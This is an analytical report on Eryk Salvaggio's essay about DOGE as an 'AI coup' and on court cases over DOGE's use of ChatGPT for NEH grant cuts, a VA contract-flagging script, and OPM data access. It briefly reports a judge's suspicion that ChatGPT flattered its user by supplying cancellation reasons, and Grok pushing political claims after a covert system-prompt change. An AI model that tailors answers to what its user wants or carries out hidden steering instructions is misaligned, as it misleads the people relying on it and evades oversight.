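# Eryk Salvaggio's essay "Anatomy of an AI Coup"

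## What the essay argues

*Anatomy of an AI Coup*, by Eryk Salvaggio, is an essay about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the body through which Elon Musk cut staff and spending across the US government in the first months of President Trump's second term. Tech Policy Press, an online magazine about technology and democracy, published it on 9 February 2025, when DOGE was twenty days old. Salvaggio argues that DOGE used artificial intelligence mainly as an excuse. He says that by announcing that software could do the work of government, Musk and his allies could push out the civil service (the permanent, non-elected staff of the agencies) and take over decisions that belong to Congress, without having to win a public argument about either. He calls this an "AI coup".

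Salvaggio came to the subject from art. In his teens he belonged to the net.art movement, whose members used the early web as their medium, according to the Australian National University's *Eryk Salvaggio*. He has master's degrees in media and communications and in applied cybernetics, according to metaLab at Harvard's *Eryk Salvaggio*. By Salvaggio's account, he then researched emerging technology for the Swiss government in San Francisco and advised a philanthropic foundation. In 2025 he held a writing fellowship at Tech Policy Press and won a scholarship for doctoral research on AI at Cambridge. He openly criticizes the AI industry. He announced the essay in a newsletter, Cybernetic Forests' *Anatomy of an AI Coup*, along with a paper he had co-written against treating artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) as the goal of AI research.

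### DOGE in February 2025

Trump created DOGE by executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The order, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (Federal Register, 2025), renamed the US Digital Service rather than creating a new department. President Obama had set up the service in 2014 as a team of technologists, and its specialists had helped repair the government's health-insurance website, as Roll Call reported in *'DOGE' formally established under White House* (2025). The renamed service got an administrator who reported to the White House chief of staff, and a temporary organization within it was due to end on 4 July 2026. Every agency had to have a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer.

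The order gave DOGE's purpose as modernizing federal technology and software. To that end, it required agency heads to grant full and prompt access to all unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed, and overrode earlier orders and regulations that would have blocked that access. It did not mention AI or direct DOGE to dismiss staff or cancel programmes. These omissions are a starting point for anyone who suspects that the stated purpose was not the real one.

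Musk led the effort for about four months. In November 2025 the federal personnel director, Scott Kupor, said that DOGE no longer existed, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-DOGE 'doesn't exist' with eight months left on its charter* (2025). The White House called the report false and pointed to 78 contracts that DOGE had just eliminated. Looking back after a year, Brookings described DOGE's status as unclear.

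Salvaggio was working from about three weeks of news. He wrote that DOGE had tried to take over the Treasury system that pays out federal money and had in effect disbanded USAID, the foreign aid agency. Young engineers had turned up at agencies and taken control of computer systems, some without giving their full names. On 8 February, a federal judge temporarily blocked DOGE from taxpayer information at the Treasury, citing the risk of leaks and hacking, GZERO Media reported.

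Plans for AI were less substantial. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and vehicles and helps other agencies with purchasing, was preparing a chatbot called GSAi to make its staff more productive, according to SiliconANGLE's *DOGE reportedly seeking to develop 'GSAi' government chatbot* (2025). Salvaggio treats GSAi as Musk's project, which may be only partly right. By March, about 1,500 workers had the chatbot, and Fortune (2025), citing WIRED, reported that it had been in development for months and that DOGE had sped it up. DOGE was then seven weeks old, so the project probably began before it.

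Thomas Shedd, the man pushing AI at the GSA, managed software integration at Tesla, Musk's car company, until January 2025, according to his financial disclosure in ProPublica's *Thomas Shedd*. Salvaggio quotes him saying that the government needed "a centralized data repository" to analyse its contracts. Shedd also told his new staff that the administration would deploy AI widely and wanted AI agents to write software for many agencies, according to a recording reported in 404 Media's *Things Are Going to Get Intense*. To catch fraud, he proposed linking login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service, to sensitive systems such as Social Security. When an employee objected that the Privacy Act forbids agencies to share personal information without consent, Shedd answered that they should try to get consent but push forward anyway.

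### From excuse to crisis

Salvaggio argues that talking about AI lets officials avoid political debate. An official who wants to get rid of a workforce, a regulator or some form of accountability would normally have to explain why it should go, and might lose the argument. If the official announces instead that AI can do the job, people discuss how the software would work and when it could begin, and stop discussing whether the thing should go at all. Nobody has to show that the software works for this to happen. Salvaggio calls AI "a technology for manufacturing excuses" and describes the effect as offloading politics onto machines.

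Salvaggio claims that the stated reason is a pretext, and such claims are hard to prove. An official who sincerely expects AI to replace a department will make the same announcement as one who only wants the department closed. Their conduct might reveal the difference, such as whether anyone tried out the replacement before the dismissals and whether the closure went ahead after the trial went badly. In February 2025 there was little conduct of that kind to examine, and Salvaggio mostly infers the motive from the sequence of events.

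Salvaggio thinks the excuse works because of a "productivity myth". People who believe it see a government office as a machine for producing services, information and decisions, so they count anything that produces the same output faster as an improvement. He sees the way a democracy reaches a decision, through debate, deliberation and consensus, as part of the decision itself. His main example is the federal budget. Under the Constitution, elected representatives decide how much money each programme gets, but they would have nothing left to decide if an analyst with a language model could "find" the efficient budget.

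Salvaggio's budget example is good, but much of agencies' work is different. Nobody deliberates over the wording of a routine memo, and reporters listed faster memo drafting as one of GSAi's uses. Salvaggio asserts that DOGE wanted to automate democratic decisions, not paperwork, but the early reports showed plans to automate paperwork and a demand for data that could serve either purpose. To support his argument, he needs evidence that software, or the few people running it, took over choices that Congress or accountable officials used to make.

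Salvaggio next argues that the replacement only has to look like a plausible rival to human judgment until the staff are gone, even if it is never any good, because an office that can be emptied in days takes years to rebuild. He relies on the recording of Shedd, who told his staff that many programmes would still have to exist as the government shrank, and that this was a "huge opportunity for technology and automation". In that account, the cuts come first and create the demand for technology. The recording is the essay's best evidence, though a sincere believer in automation could have said the same thing.

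When the staff leave, the institution loses their knowledge and, with it, its sense of purpose. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from text to predict and produce language. Its operator steers it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually cannot see. Salvaggio argues that whoever writes those instructions can direct the emptied agency to any purpose. At the Shedd meeting, a civil servant told Shedd in front of colleagues that the law forbade a change he had proposed. A chatbot under Shedd's control would raise that objection only if its makers had built it to do so, and its operator could try to instruct it not to.

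Salvaggio argues that if the system then breaks down, its makers would benefit. Only they would know how to maintain and upgrade it, the old staff would no longer be there to take the work back, and each breakdown would be a reason to hand more of it to private contractors. He names ChatGPT Gov, OpenAI's version of its chatbot for government, as a product ready to take on such work. He also says the builders "must know" that their systems are unsuitable, but offers no evidence for this. One objection to his argument is that suppliers whose products fail often lose the contract. Failure helps a supplier only when the customer cannot go elsewhere, so this part of the argument depends heavily on agencies having already lost their staff and buying systems that no competitor can take over.

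Salvaggio also describes threats to universities, whose experts might notice these problems. Reported lists of keywords flagged applications to the National Science Foundation, a major federal funder of basic research, for rejection. The lists included "bias", "underrepresented" and "systemic", words that researchers need to study how automated systems go wrong for minorities. He also cites Trump's 2023 campaign proposal to fund a free-standing online university by taxing, fining and suing rich private ones. Without enough money, universities would lose scientists to the companies whose products those scientists might have examined. Congress would also struggle to scrutinize these systems, since the administration could refuse to explain their outputs on grounds of security, commercial secrecy or the supposed impenetrability of neural networks.

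According to Salvaggio, the first sign that the coup was complete would be an automated system controlling what Congress now oversees, namely government spending and programmes established by statute. This standard is demanding, and it is useful because it distinguishes a completed coup from the many smaller uses of AI that he also objects to.

The last step is a national crisis. Salvaggio imagines AI-written code that relies on a compromised outside component and gives a foreign adversary access to federal data. He says this may be the best case. In a worse one, a model invents a fact about something essential, other automated systems act on it, and people die. He expects the public would then turn to the companies that built the systems, partly because years of warnings about existential risk had taught legislators to see AI as a danger that only Silicon Valley could control. He borrows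 from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that the atom bomb forces a rigid, authoritarian chain of command on any country that owns one. His precedent for the political response is the reaction to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap language model had alarmed Washington a few weeks earlier. Politicians of both parties declared their support for American AI companies, and Salvaggio expects a domestic disaster to have the same effect.

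He did not think any of this was certain to happen. It depended on a passive public, a compliant bureaucracy, an idle Congress and judges who acted too late, and the Treasury ruling had put the last of these in doubt the day before he published. He argues that DOGE moved fast because it could never have built public consent for the project. He warns opponents not to let the administration cast every defence of a public service as a defence of waste. He also warns them not to argue about what a particular system can do, since the companies will always promise that the next version will do better. He wants them to ask who controls the systems rather than whether they can be trusted, and to argue that voters should keep the final say however good the software becomes.

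### The sequel of June 2025

Musk left DOGE at the end of May 2025. Five days after the farewell press conference, Salvaggio returned to the subject in *Musk, AI, and the Weaponization of 'Administrative Error'* (2025). He now described Musk, waving a chainsaw, as part of the spectacle, a public face that drew attention away from the slower work of automating the agencies. He argued that savings had not been the point, citing an analysis in The Atlantic that federal spending in February and March was $86 billion, or 7 percent, higher than a year before. The figure is weak evidence about motives, because total spending includes pensions and interest on the debt, which DOGE did not control, and a sincere attempt to cut spending can fail.

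In February, Salvaggio treated failure as leading to a crisis that only the systems' builders could fix, but by June he saw it as useful to officials every day. He wrote that language models are "not just text generators but pretext generators" because they let officials do what they want and blame the tool for the result. When reporters found invented citations, of the kind language models produce, in a health report from a commission under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the administration blamed "formatting errors". When it deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia, it called this an "administrative error" and then said it had no authority to correct it.

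Salvaggio does not suggest that AI played any part in the Abrego Garcia case, which matters for his thesis because officials who can blame an error on paperwork do not need a language model to escape blame. AI might make the excuse easier to use, or available for more kinds of decision, but the June essay does not show that it has.

Salvaggio's example of hidden control over a model is Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 it began answering questions about subjects such as baseball with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Someone had altered its system prompt. The company said the change broke its own policies, and the change was blamed on a rogue employee. Days later Grok produced Holocaust denial, which xAI attributed to a programming error. Salvaggio concludes that anyone who controls a model can change its instructions at any time, and that outsiders learn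 of it only if they notice the result or the company tells them. He was particularly worried about government use, because Palantir, a data company with large federal contracts, had agreed to build Grok into its platform.

The Grok affair is solid support for the essay's February claim about system prompts. A model controlled by Elon Musk, the essay's central figure, gave political answers to people who had asked about something else. The affair also shows how quickly the public can catch a clumsy change to a chatbot that anyone can use. Far fewer people would be able to notice a change to a chatbot used inside one agency, and a subtler instruction might never produce an answer strange enough to report.

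The two essays together have a weakness that neither has alone: their combined theory fits every outcome, so outcomes cannot confirm it. If the AI works, the staff are redundant. If it fails badly, the builders profit from the repair, and if it fails in small ways, officials have someone to blame. Only evidence about what people intended and who made which decision can confirm the theory.

### How much depends on the AI being bad

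Salvaggio's case rests partly on a technical premise. He calls it a delusion that "word prediction technologies make meaningful inferences about the world", and he says failure was inevitable because no AI system was suited to governing.

AI progress has made the first claim outdated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In March 2025, a month after the essay, the figure was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. On METR's tasks, most of them in software, the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. To complete three days' worth of programming, a model must work out what a program will do and why it went wrong, and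 those are inferences about the world. Salvaggio based his claim about what the models could never do on how they learn. But predicting text well can require understanding what the text is about, and developers have since added much more training in which a model attempts problems in code or mathematics and learns from whether its answer was right.

The claim that failure is inevitable holds up better. Models do less well on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding which research deserves public money is closer to those tasks than to fixing a program. Benchmarks may also overstate what models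 can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compared forecasts that extend METR's measure with figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and found that at an 80 percent success rate the forecasts overstated task length by 33 and 41 times. Still, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on the hard-to-score tasks as well. Salvaggio had good reason to distrust the chatbots that agencies could install in early 2025, but the evidence no longer supports the much larger claim that failure must follow whenever a government relies on AI.

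The parts of the argument about a profitable breakdown and a national crisis depend on the AI working badly. If the systems mostly work, there is little to repair and no disaster to exploit, although an agency may still depend on the one company that knows how to maintain its software. The attack on universities requires only control over grants, regardless of how well the AI works.

The earlier steps get stronger as the models improve. "AI can do it" is more persuasive when it is true, but it can still be a pretext. An official may close an office for political reasons and accurately point to software that does the same work. The productivity myth is also easier to defend when the software's output is as good as people's. Managers find it easier to dismiss people when the replacement performs well in a trial, and if it keeps working, no failures force them to hire anyone back, so the loss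 of knowledge is more likely to be permanent. A capable model can also carry out a hidden instruction more skillfully than Grok did when it brought up South Africa in answers about baseball.

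## Grants and contracts: when DOGE used AI to choose what to cut

In the spring of 2025, DOGE staff used language models to choose which grants to cancel at one agency and which contracts to cancel at another. Sworn testimony in the first case and leaked code in the second show how they did this. Salvaggio did not have this kind of evidence in February. If he is right that AI is a technology for manufacturing excuses, the people involved should have known what they wanted before they used the software. The other possibilities are that the AI made the decisions or helped officials make them.

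### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research, archives, museums and public programmes in subjects such as history and literature. Congress created it in 1965 and set much of the procedure for awarding its money. Outside experts judge the applications, the staff make recommendations, a council of mostly private citizens reviews them, and the chair decides. Once made, an award was rarely cancelled. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of cancellations, where the recipient had broken the terms.

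Between 1 and 3 April 2025, DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. Associations of scholars and writers sued, and Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal court in Manhattan decided the case in May 2026. Much of the evidence about DOGE's methods comes from that lawsuit, and her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets it out.

On his first day in office, Trump had ordered agencies to end programmes and grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as far as the law allowed. NEH staff went through the grants made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before joining the administration.

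Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words on a list headed "Detection Codes", which included "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "citizenship", "melting pot" and "gay", and had sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He counted a grant for a book about HIV/AIDS activism in prisons among the craziest. On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent the acting chair, Michael McDonald, a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants with about $322 million unspent, and wrote that the money "can presumably be clawed back".

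Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked as not applicable. He gave it the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond factually in less than 120 characters, beginning with yes or no. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. The spreadsheet of answers covers 1,162 grants, according to the list of court exhibits published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), one of the plaintiffs.

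The High Point Museum, a history museum in North Carolina, had a $349,000 grant to replace its ageing heating and cooling system so that its collections would last longer. Fox asked ChatGPT whether the project related to DEI "at all", and it answered yes. *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the explanation in the spreadsheet, which said that better conditions for the collections fitted "the goal of providing greater access to diverse audiences". Fox's wording made answers like this likely, because nearly every museum project serves the public in some way and the public is diverse. His question also did not allow for degrees, so a new heating system could get the same answer as a course in diversity training. The museum had already begun the work when DOGE cancelled the grant, and it recovered about 70 percent of the money.

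Rogelberg found 11 requests for heating and cooling equipment in the spreadsheet. ChatGPT had flagged two of them, one from a Vermont museum that had mentioned climate change. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and had produced them to suit him. That may have happened in some cases, but if ChatGPT had done this consistently, it would presumably have flagged more than two of the 11. A vague question, with answers that depended on incidental words in the descriptions, explains the pattern at least as well.

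It is less clear how much ChatGPT's answers mattered. McMahon counted 1,057 cancelled grants that DOGE had marked as DEI. Rogelberg says ChatGPT flagged all 1,057, out of 1,163, but Fox's final lists combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings. According to ACLS, Fox marked as DEI every grant that the staff had considered a risk, so ChatGPT probably did not flag all 1,057.

DOGE then moved to cancel nearly everything else from the Biden years. By 3 April, 22 days after the first meeting, 97 percent of the agency's active grants had been terminated, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). DOGE's lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, and it spared only about 40 Biden-era grants, largely archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. On these figures,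 some 420 of the listed grants had no DEI mark, so DOGE moved to cancel roughly nine in ten of the grants it had not marked as DEI. A "no" from ChatGPT can therefore have protected very few people.

Fox and Cavanaugh decided which grants to cancel, and did not tell McDonald, the acting chair, that they had used ChatGPT. On 31 March, Fox told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up. On 1 April, McDonald wrote to Fox that where the stated reason showed no DEI component, there was "no justification" for cancelling the grant. He noted that DOGE also wanted to cancel grants to help reduce the deficit, and conceded that "it's your decision". They rejected his advice, and Fox sent the cancellation notices under McDonald's name from an email account outside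 the agency.

The acting head of the agency told DOGE that some of the reasons for cancelling grants were unsound, and DOGE went ahead with the cancellations within a day or two. Someone who relied on ChatGPT to get the right answer would have wanted to know where it had gone wrong. McMahon noted that nobody could identify a grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. It looks as though Fox used ChatGPT mainly to write reasons for cancellations that he and Cavanaugh already wanted.

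Two things don't fit the pretext thesis so well. First, Fox defended several of ChatGPT's answers under oath. ChatGPT had flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an atrocity against Black Americans in the years after the Civil War, and Fox agreed, apparently sincerely, that this was DEI because "It's focused on a singular race." Second, the political motive was never secret. The president's order named DEI as the target, and in May 2025 DOGE announced on X that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes".

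The government kept quiet about its use of AI. In the notices, Fox cited the agency's priorities and the president's agenda but did not mention ChatGPT. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which showed that DOGE had used it. The evidence emerged only after McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. This fits poorly with Salvaggio's February argument, which depends on officials announcing that AI can do a job, because nobody announced that at the NEH. It fits better with his June argument about escaping blame, because the government's lawyers later blamed ChatGPT.

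### The ruling of May 2026

On 7 May 2026, McMahon granted the plaintiffs summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that is available when the essential facts are not in dispute. She found that the cancellations violated the First Amendment in two ways. First, the government cancelled grants for their supposed link to DEI. The government may choose its own message, but NEH grants fund the speech of private scholars and institutions, and the government may not take that money back because it dislikes their point of view. Second, it cancelled other grants because the Biden administration had awarded them, which she found penalized people for a perceived political association.

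She also found that DOGE had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and similar characteristics as grounds for cancellation. In one of her examples, ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions on the experiences of Chinese American veterans, and no for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss books about war.

The remaining ground was that DOGE had no power to cancel the grants. Congress gave authority over them to the NEH's chair, and the executive orders the government relied on allowed DOGE only to advise. McMahon called McDonald's name on the notices "a fig leaf". She added that the law directs the NEH to support work on the cultures of minority and tribal communities, so DOGE had disqualified grants for covering some of the subjects that Congress had asked the agency to fund.

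The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination between viewpoints. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and set the test that each grant had to pass, and Fox had copied the answers word for word into his lists. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and compared the government to a lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases and then blames the chatbot. Her reasoning does not depend on ChatGPT having done the job badly. A better model would probably not have flagged the museum's heating system, but DOGE would still have been cancelling grants for their viewpoint.

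The excuse failed, at least with this judge, but that took 13 months, sworn testimony from the officials involved, and a court order for documents the government had not handed over. Without the lawsuit, the recipients might never have learned that ChatGPT was involved.

The case also comes close to meeting Salvaggio's own test for a completed coup, which is that an automated system controls spending that Congress now oversees. Congress had appropriated the money, and people with no legal authority over it took it away. But Fox and Cavanaugh had control, and the software did not constrain them. They wanted to clear out grants from the Biden years, and could probably have cancelled most of the same ones with a keyword list instead of ChatGPT.

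McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations. In 2025, she had ordered it not to commit the money elsewhere while the case went on. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reported that it was unclear just after the ruling whether the government would appeal. By 30 June, the NEH had begun to restore the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026). McMahon left open the possibility that recipients still owed money would have to bring a separate claim in another court.

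The plaintiffs also appealed. McMahon had dismissed their claims about the wider dismantling of the agency in 2025, and they asked a higher court to consider the closed offices and eliminated programmes, with a hearing set for 29 May 2026 (ACLS, 2026). The ruling on the grants did not reverse those closures and cuts, which so far supports Salvaggio's warning that an emptied office recovers slowly.

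### The veterans' contracts

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics for former members of the armed forces, and it relies on private companies for many services. In February 2025, Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The VA had about 76,000 contracts. On 17 March, DOGE sent the VA Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer who had founded a small e-commerce company and had no experience of government or health care. By the next day he had written a script, partly with the help of AI, to find contracts that the VA could do without and label them "munchable". ProPublica (2025), an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and its results and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and government purchasing. All of them found the code flawed.

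The script gave a language model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. The model extracted details such as the contract's number and total value, then went through the same excerpt a second time and labeled the contract "munchable" or not. Lavingia had instructed it to spare whatever directly supported patient care and to flag work that was several steps removed from patients or that the VA's own staff could do. He also told it to flag anything related to DEI, a term that he, like Fox, did not define.

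The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It also recorded about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were available in public databases, so no model was needed to find them. ProPublica also reviewed the instructions and the model's explanations. The model flagged internet service for VA offices because the service was "multiple layers removed" from patient care. In another case, it found none of the details it was looking for, treated the contract as administrative support, and flagged it. That contract was to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely.

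The models were already old at the time. Lavingia said he had to use one that the VA already had under contract, and he gave it only a small part of each document, although OpenAI had models that could take in more than 50 times as much text. Better models were available to buy that month, and one from late 2026 that read each contract in full would probably avoid most of these mistakes. But no model could determine from the contract whether the VA had anyone free to take over a contractor's work.

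Both Lavingia and the VA say people made the decisions. Lavingia told ProPublica that he gave VA employees his list, with the munchable contracts at the top, that they corrected the wrong values, and that nobody ended a contract "without human review". VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz said contracting experts and senior staff were among those who reviewed each case before a cancellation. He called the exercise a "commonsense precedent".

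The numbers give them some support. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, far fewer than the script had flagged. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts among those cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments and another for analysing blood samples in a VA research project. If the department had picked its 600 at random from all 76,000 contracts, about 16 of them would have been on a list of 2,000 anyway. The true overlap may be much larger, because the VA would not release the details and reporters had to confirm cases one at a time. The known count doesn't show that the script led to the cancellations.

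The quality of the human reviews is unclear. Many people inside the VA told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, DOGE had sometimes given staff very little time to defend a contract, in one case a few hours, and an internal email limited the defence to 255 characters. Such reviews would not have caught many of the script's mistakes. ProPublica did not establish whether later reviews were any better. Senate Democrats called for a federal investigation. On the evidence so far, the AI informed the VA's decisions, but nobody outside the department can measure how much.

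Lavingia himself does not appear to have used the script as a pretext. He published a version of it, with Musk's approval, and invited others to improve it. DOGE dismissed him after he talked to Fast Company about his work. He then told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." In GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025), Brandon Roberts, one of the reporters on the story, described him as "maybe a true believer" in DOGE's stated mission of making government work better.

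The administration's 30-day deadline also explains a good deal. Lavingia said that nobody could review that many contracts by hand in that time, and that even with code it was "not really possible". By setting that deadline, the administration made some kind of shortcut nearly certain, whatever Lavingia believed about the tool.

Other details fit Salvaggio's account better. ProPublica found that when Lavingia revised his instructions in response to earlier errors, he did so only to make the model flag more contracts. He thought someone at DOGE had probably complained that the model was "not being aggressive enough". A team that cared mainly about accuracy would also have revised the instructions to stop the model from flagging things like the internet service.

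The model also flagged more than 500 contracts on the ground that VA staff could easily do the work. The department had a hiring freeze at the time, as Lavingia acknowledged, and the administration aimed to cut about 80,000 of the department's nearly 500,000 employees. This resembles the merely plausible replacement that Salvaggio described, except that the supposed replacements were the VA's own employees, and AI was only used to claim that they could do the work.

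## Federal data and federal staff: what DOGE gained control of

The best evidence of how much federal data DOGE gained access to under Trump's order comes from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. OPM holds personal records on tens of millions of current and former federal employees, job applicants, and their relatives.

OPM gave people working for DOGE access to at least 14 of its systems on 20 January 2025 and shortly afterwards, according to *Opinion and Order* (2025), a preliminary ruling by Denise Cote, a federal judge in Manhattan. One system stores employees' personnel files, including their Social Security numbers, bank details and home addresses. Others hold payroll data, performance reviews, job applications and health insurance records. Federal workers cannot opt out of these systems, some of which keep their data permanently. OPM had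 particular reason to be careful because hackers had stolen its background-check information on more than 21 million people in 2015.

An audit by OPM's security staff listed 20 people with access, including three of the agency's new leaders. All 20 had administrative access to at least one system. Administrators can often read, change or delete anything in a system, give the same powers to others, and erase the logs of what they did. OPM's chief information officer, Gregory Hogan, told the court that administrative access did not necessarily include powers such as destroying backups, but he did not say which users had those powers. The audit showed no logins by ten of the 20 as of 6 March.

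Most of the DOGE staff whose backgrounds Cote could examine came from the technology industry, and several had worked for Musk's companies. One was 19 and another was 21. A 25-year-old who had worked at Twitter was also assigned to five other agencies, and judges in separate cases identified him as a participant in staff cuts at USAID and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders.

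### The ruling of October 2026

Two unions and several current and former federal workers sued in February 2025. Judge Cote blocked DOGE's access that June and granted the plaintiffs summary judgment on 20 October 2026. She held that OPM had violated two provisions of the Privacy Act, which Congress passed in 1974, after Watergate, partly because it feared what officials could do with computerized files.

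The Privacy Act bars an agency from disclosing a person's record to anyone, including another agency, without that person's written consent. The exception at issue lets an agency's own employees see a record if they need it to do their jobs. The government argued that the DOGE staff were OPM employees, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026). But Judge Cote found no credible reason why they needed the records.

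The other provision requires agencies to keep records secure and confidential and to guard against foreseeable threats to them. OPM normally trained new staff before they used its systems and gave each user only the access their job required. But it gave DOGE staff administrative permissions without the required privacy training, as SC Media reported in *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026).

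The government said DOGE needed the records to modernize OPM. Cote answered that earlier modernization projects had not needed them. When the US Digital Service helped improve OPM's hiring platform a few years before, a small team saw only names and possibly email addresses. She also wrote that the record gave "no support" for a finding that modernization had prompted OPM to grant such sweeping access so quickly (FedScoop, *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*, 2026). She said the government's lawyers "barely defend" the legality of the access (Rogelberg, *Judge*, 2026).

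No other court finding in the cases examined here comes as close to Salvaggio's claim that DOGE's stated reasons were a pretext for taking over data systems. Cote did not have to decide what the real motive was and did not do so, but her June 2025 opinion contains several clues. The government said that the ten people who had not logged in had no principal role in modernizing technology, and she inferred that they were working on other parts of DOGE's agenda. Staff of the former Digital Service wrote that White House interviewers had asked about their political loyalties, and that about a third of them lost their jobs on 14 February, including people who had been modernizing government technology. An administration that mainly wanted better software would have had good reason to keep them.

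Career staff at OPM quickly extracted names and email addresses from two of the systems to build a mass-mailing system. OPM used it to send federal workers an offer to resign and, later, demands that they list what they had accomplished that week. On 11 February, three weeks after the first grants of access, Trump gave DOGE teams responsibilities for shrinking the workforce.

Haste explains some of this just as well as concealment does. According to EFF (2026), the digital rights group that represented the unions, they asked Cote to stop OPM from sharing records when the justification was a "need to be prepared" for future events. That phrase suggests that officials wanted all the access they might later need, and may have had no settled plan for the data.

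DOGE got into OPM's systems within days by promising to modernize government computers, a justification that Cote rejected. Officials have made that promise for decades, and it doesn't depend on language models. The case therefore supports Salvaggio's suspicion about DOGE's motives better than it supports his theory of how AI serves as an excuse.

### Access withdrawn, remedy undecided

In July 2026 the government told Cote that no DOGE agent could still reach the plaintiffs' records, that OPM had found no evidence of anyone extracting or improperly sharing them, and that no order was needed. It had also argued that the case was moot, leaving the court nothing to decide, because OPM had new procedures and DOGE had expired. Cote disagreed. The executive order leaves the US DOGE Service in place, so in her view the end of the temporary organization "narrows, but does not eliminate" the chance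 of a repeat. She also thought the timing of OPM's reforms suggested that OPM made them more to meet deadlines in the lawsuit than to change its practices.

She has not decided on a remedy. The plaintiffs want OPM's security repaired and any copies of the data deleted. Trujillo (2026), one of their lawyers, accepts in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* that OPM has rescinded the access and that many of the DOGE agents have left the government.

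Cote ruled for the government on a separate claim that the DOGE defendants had acted beyond any legal authority, whereas McMahon had found that DOGE had no power to cancel the humanities grants. Other courts have also been more favorable to DOGE on data access. In June 2025 the Supreme Court suspended an order that had limited DOGE's access at the Social Security Administration. In a case about the labor and health departments, Judge John Bates refused summary judgment to both sides because they still disputed basic facts, including whether the agencies employed the DOGE staff, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status*. The OPM ruling is strong evidence about OPM, but it doesn't show that every agency broke the same law.

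### What Congress's auditors could not establish

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, spent 18 months trying to find out what had happened at six other agencies: the CFPB, the Department of Education, the VA, the Small Business Administration (SBA), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the weather service. It published its report, GAO's *DOGE* (2026), on 29 September.

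Four of the agencies said that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems between them, covering contracts, grants, personnel and finances. GAO could not establish whether team members could view personal information or change data. The VA, where DOGE's script had labeled contracts "munchable," and the SBA would not tell GAO which systems DOGE could access.

Evidence about safeguards was incomplete. The CFPB showed that six DOGE team members had received a privacy briefing and four had completed security training, but gave no evidence for the rest. The Education Department produced signed rules of behavior for five of its six team members and ignored repeated requests for the sixth member's.

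Two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate, DiMolfetta reported in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Six Agencies Let DOGE Into the Building* (2026) identifies them as NOAA and the SEC. NOAA's general counsel objected that the request had come from a ranking member, the most senior minority-party member of a congressional committee. The CFPB's lawyers called the inquiry a "fishing expedition". GAO replied that it had ample authority and had routinely obtained such information before, FedScoop reported in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026).

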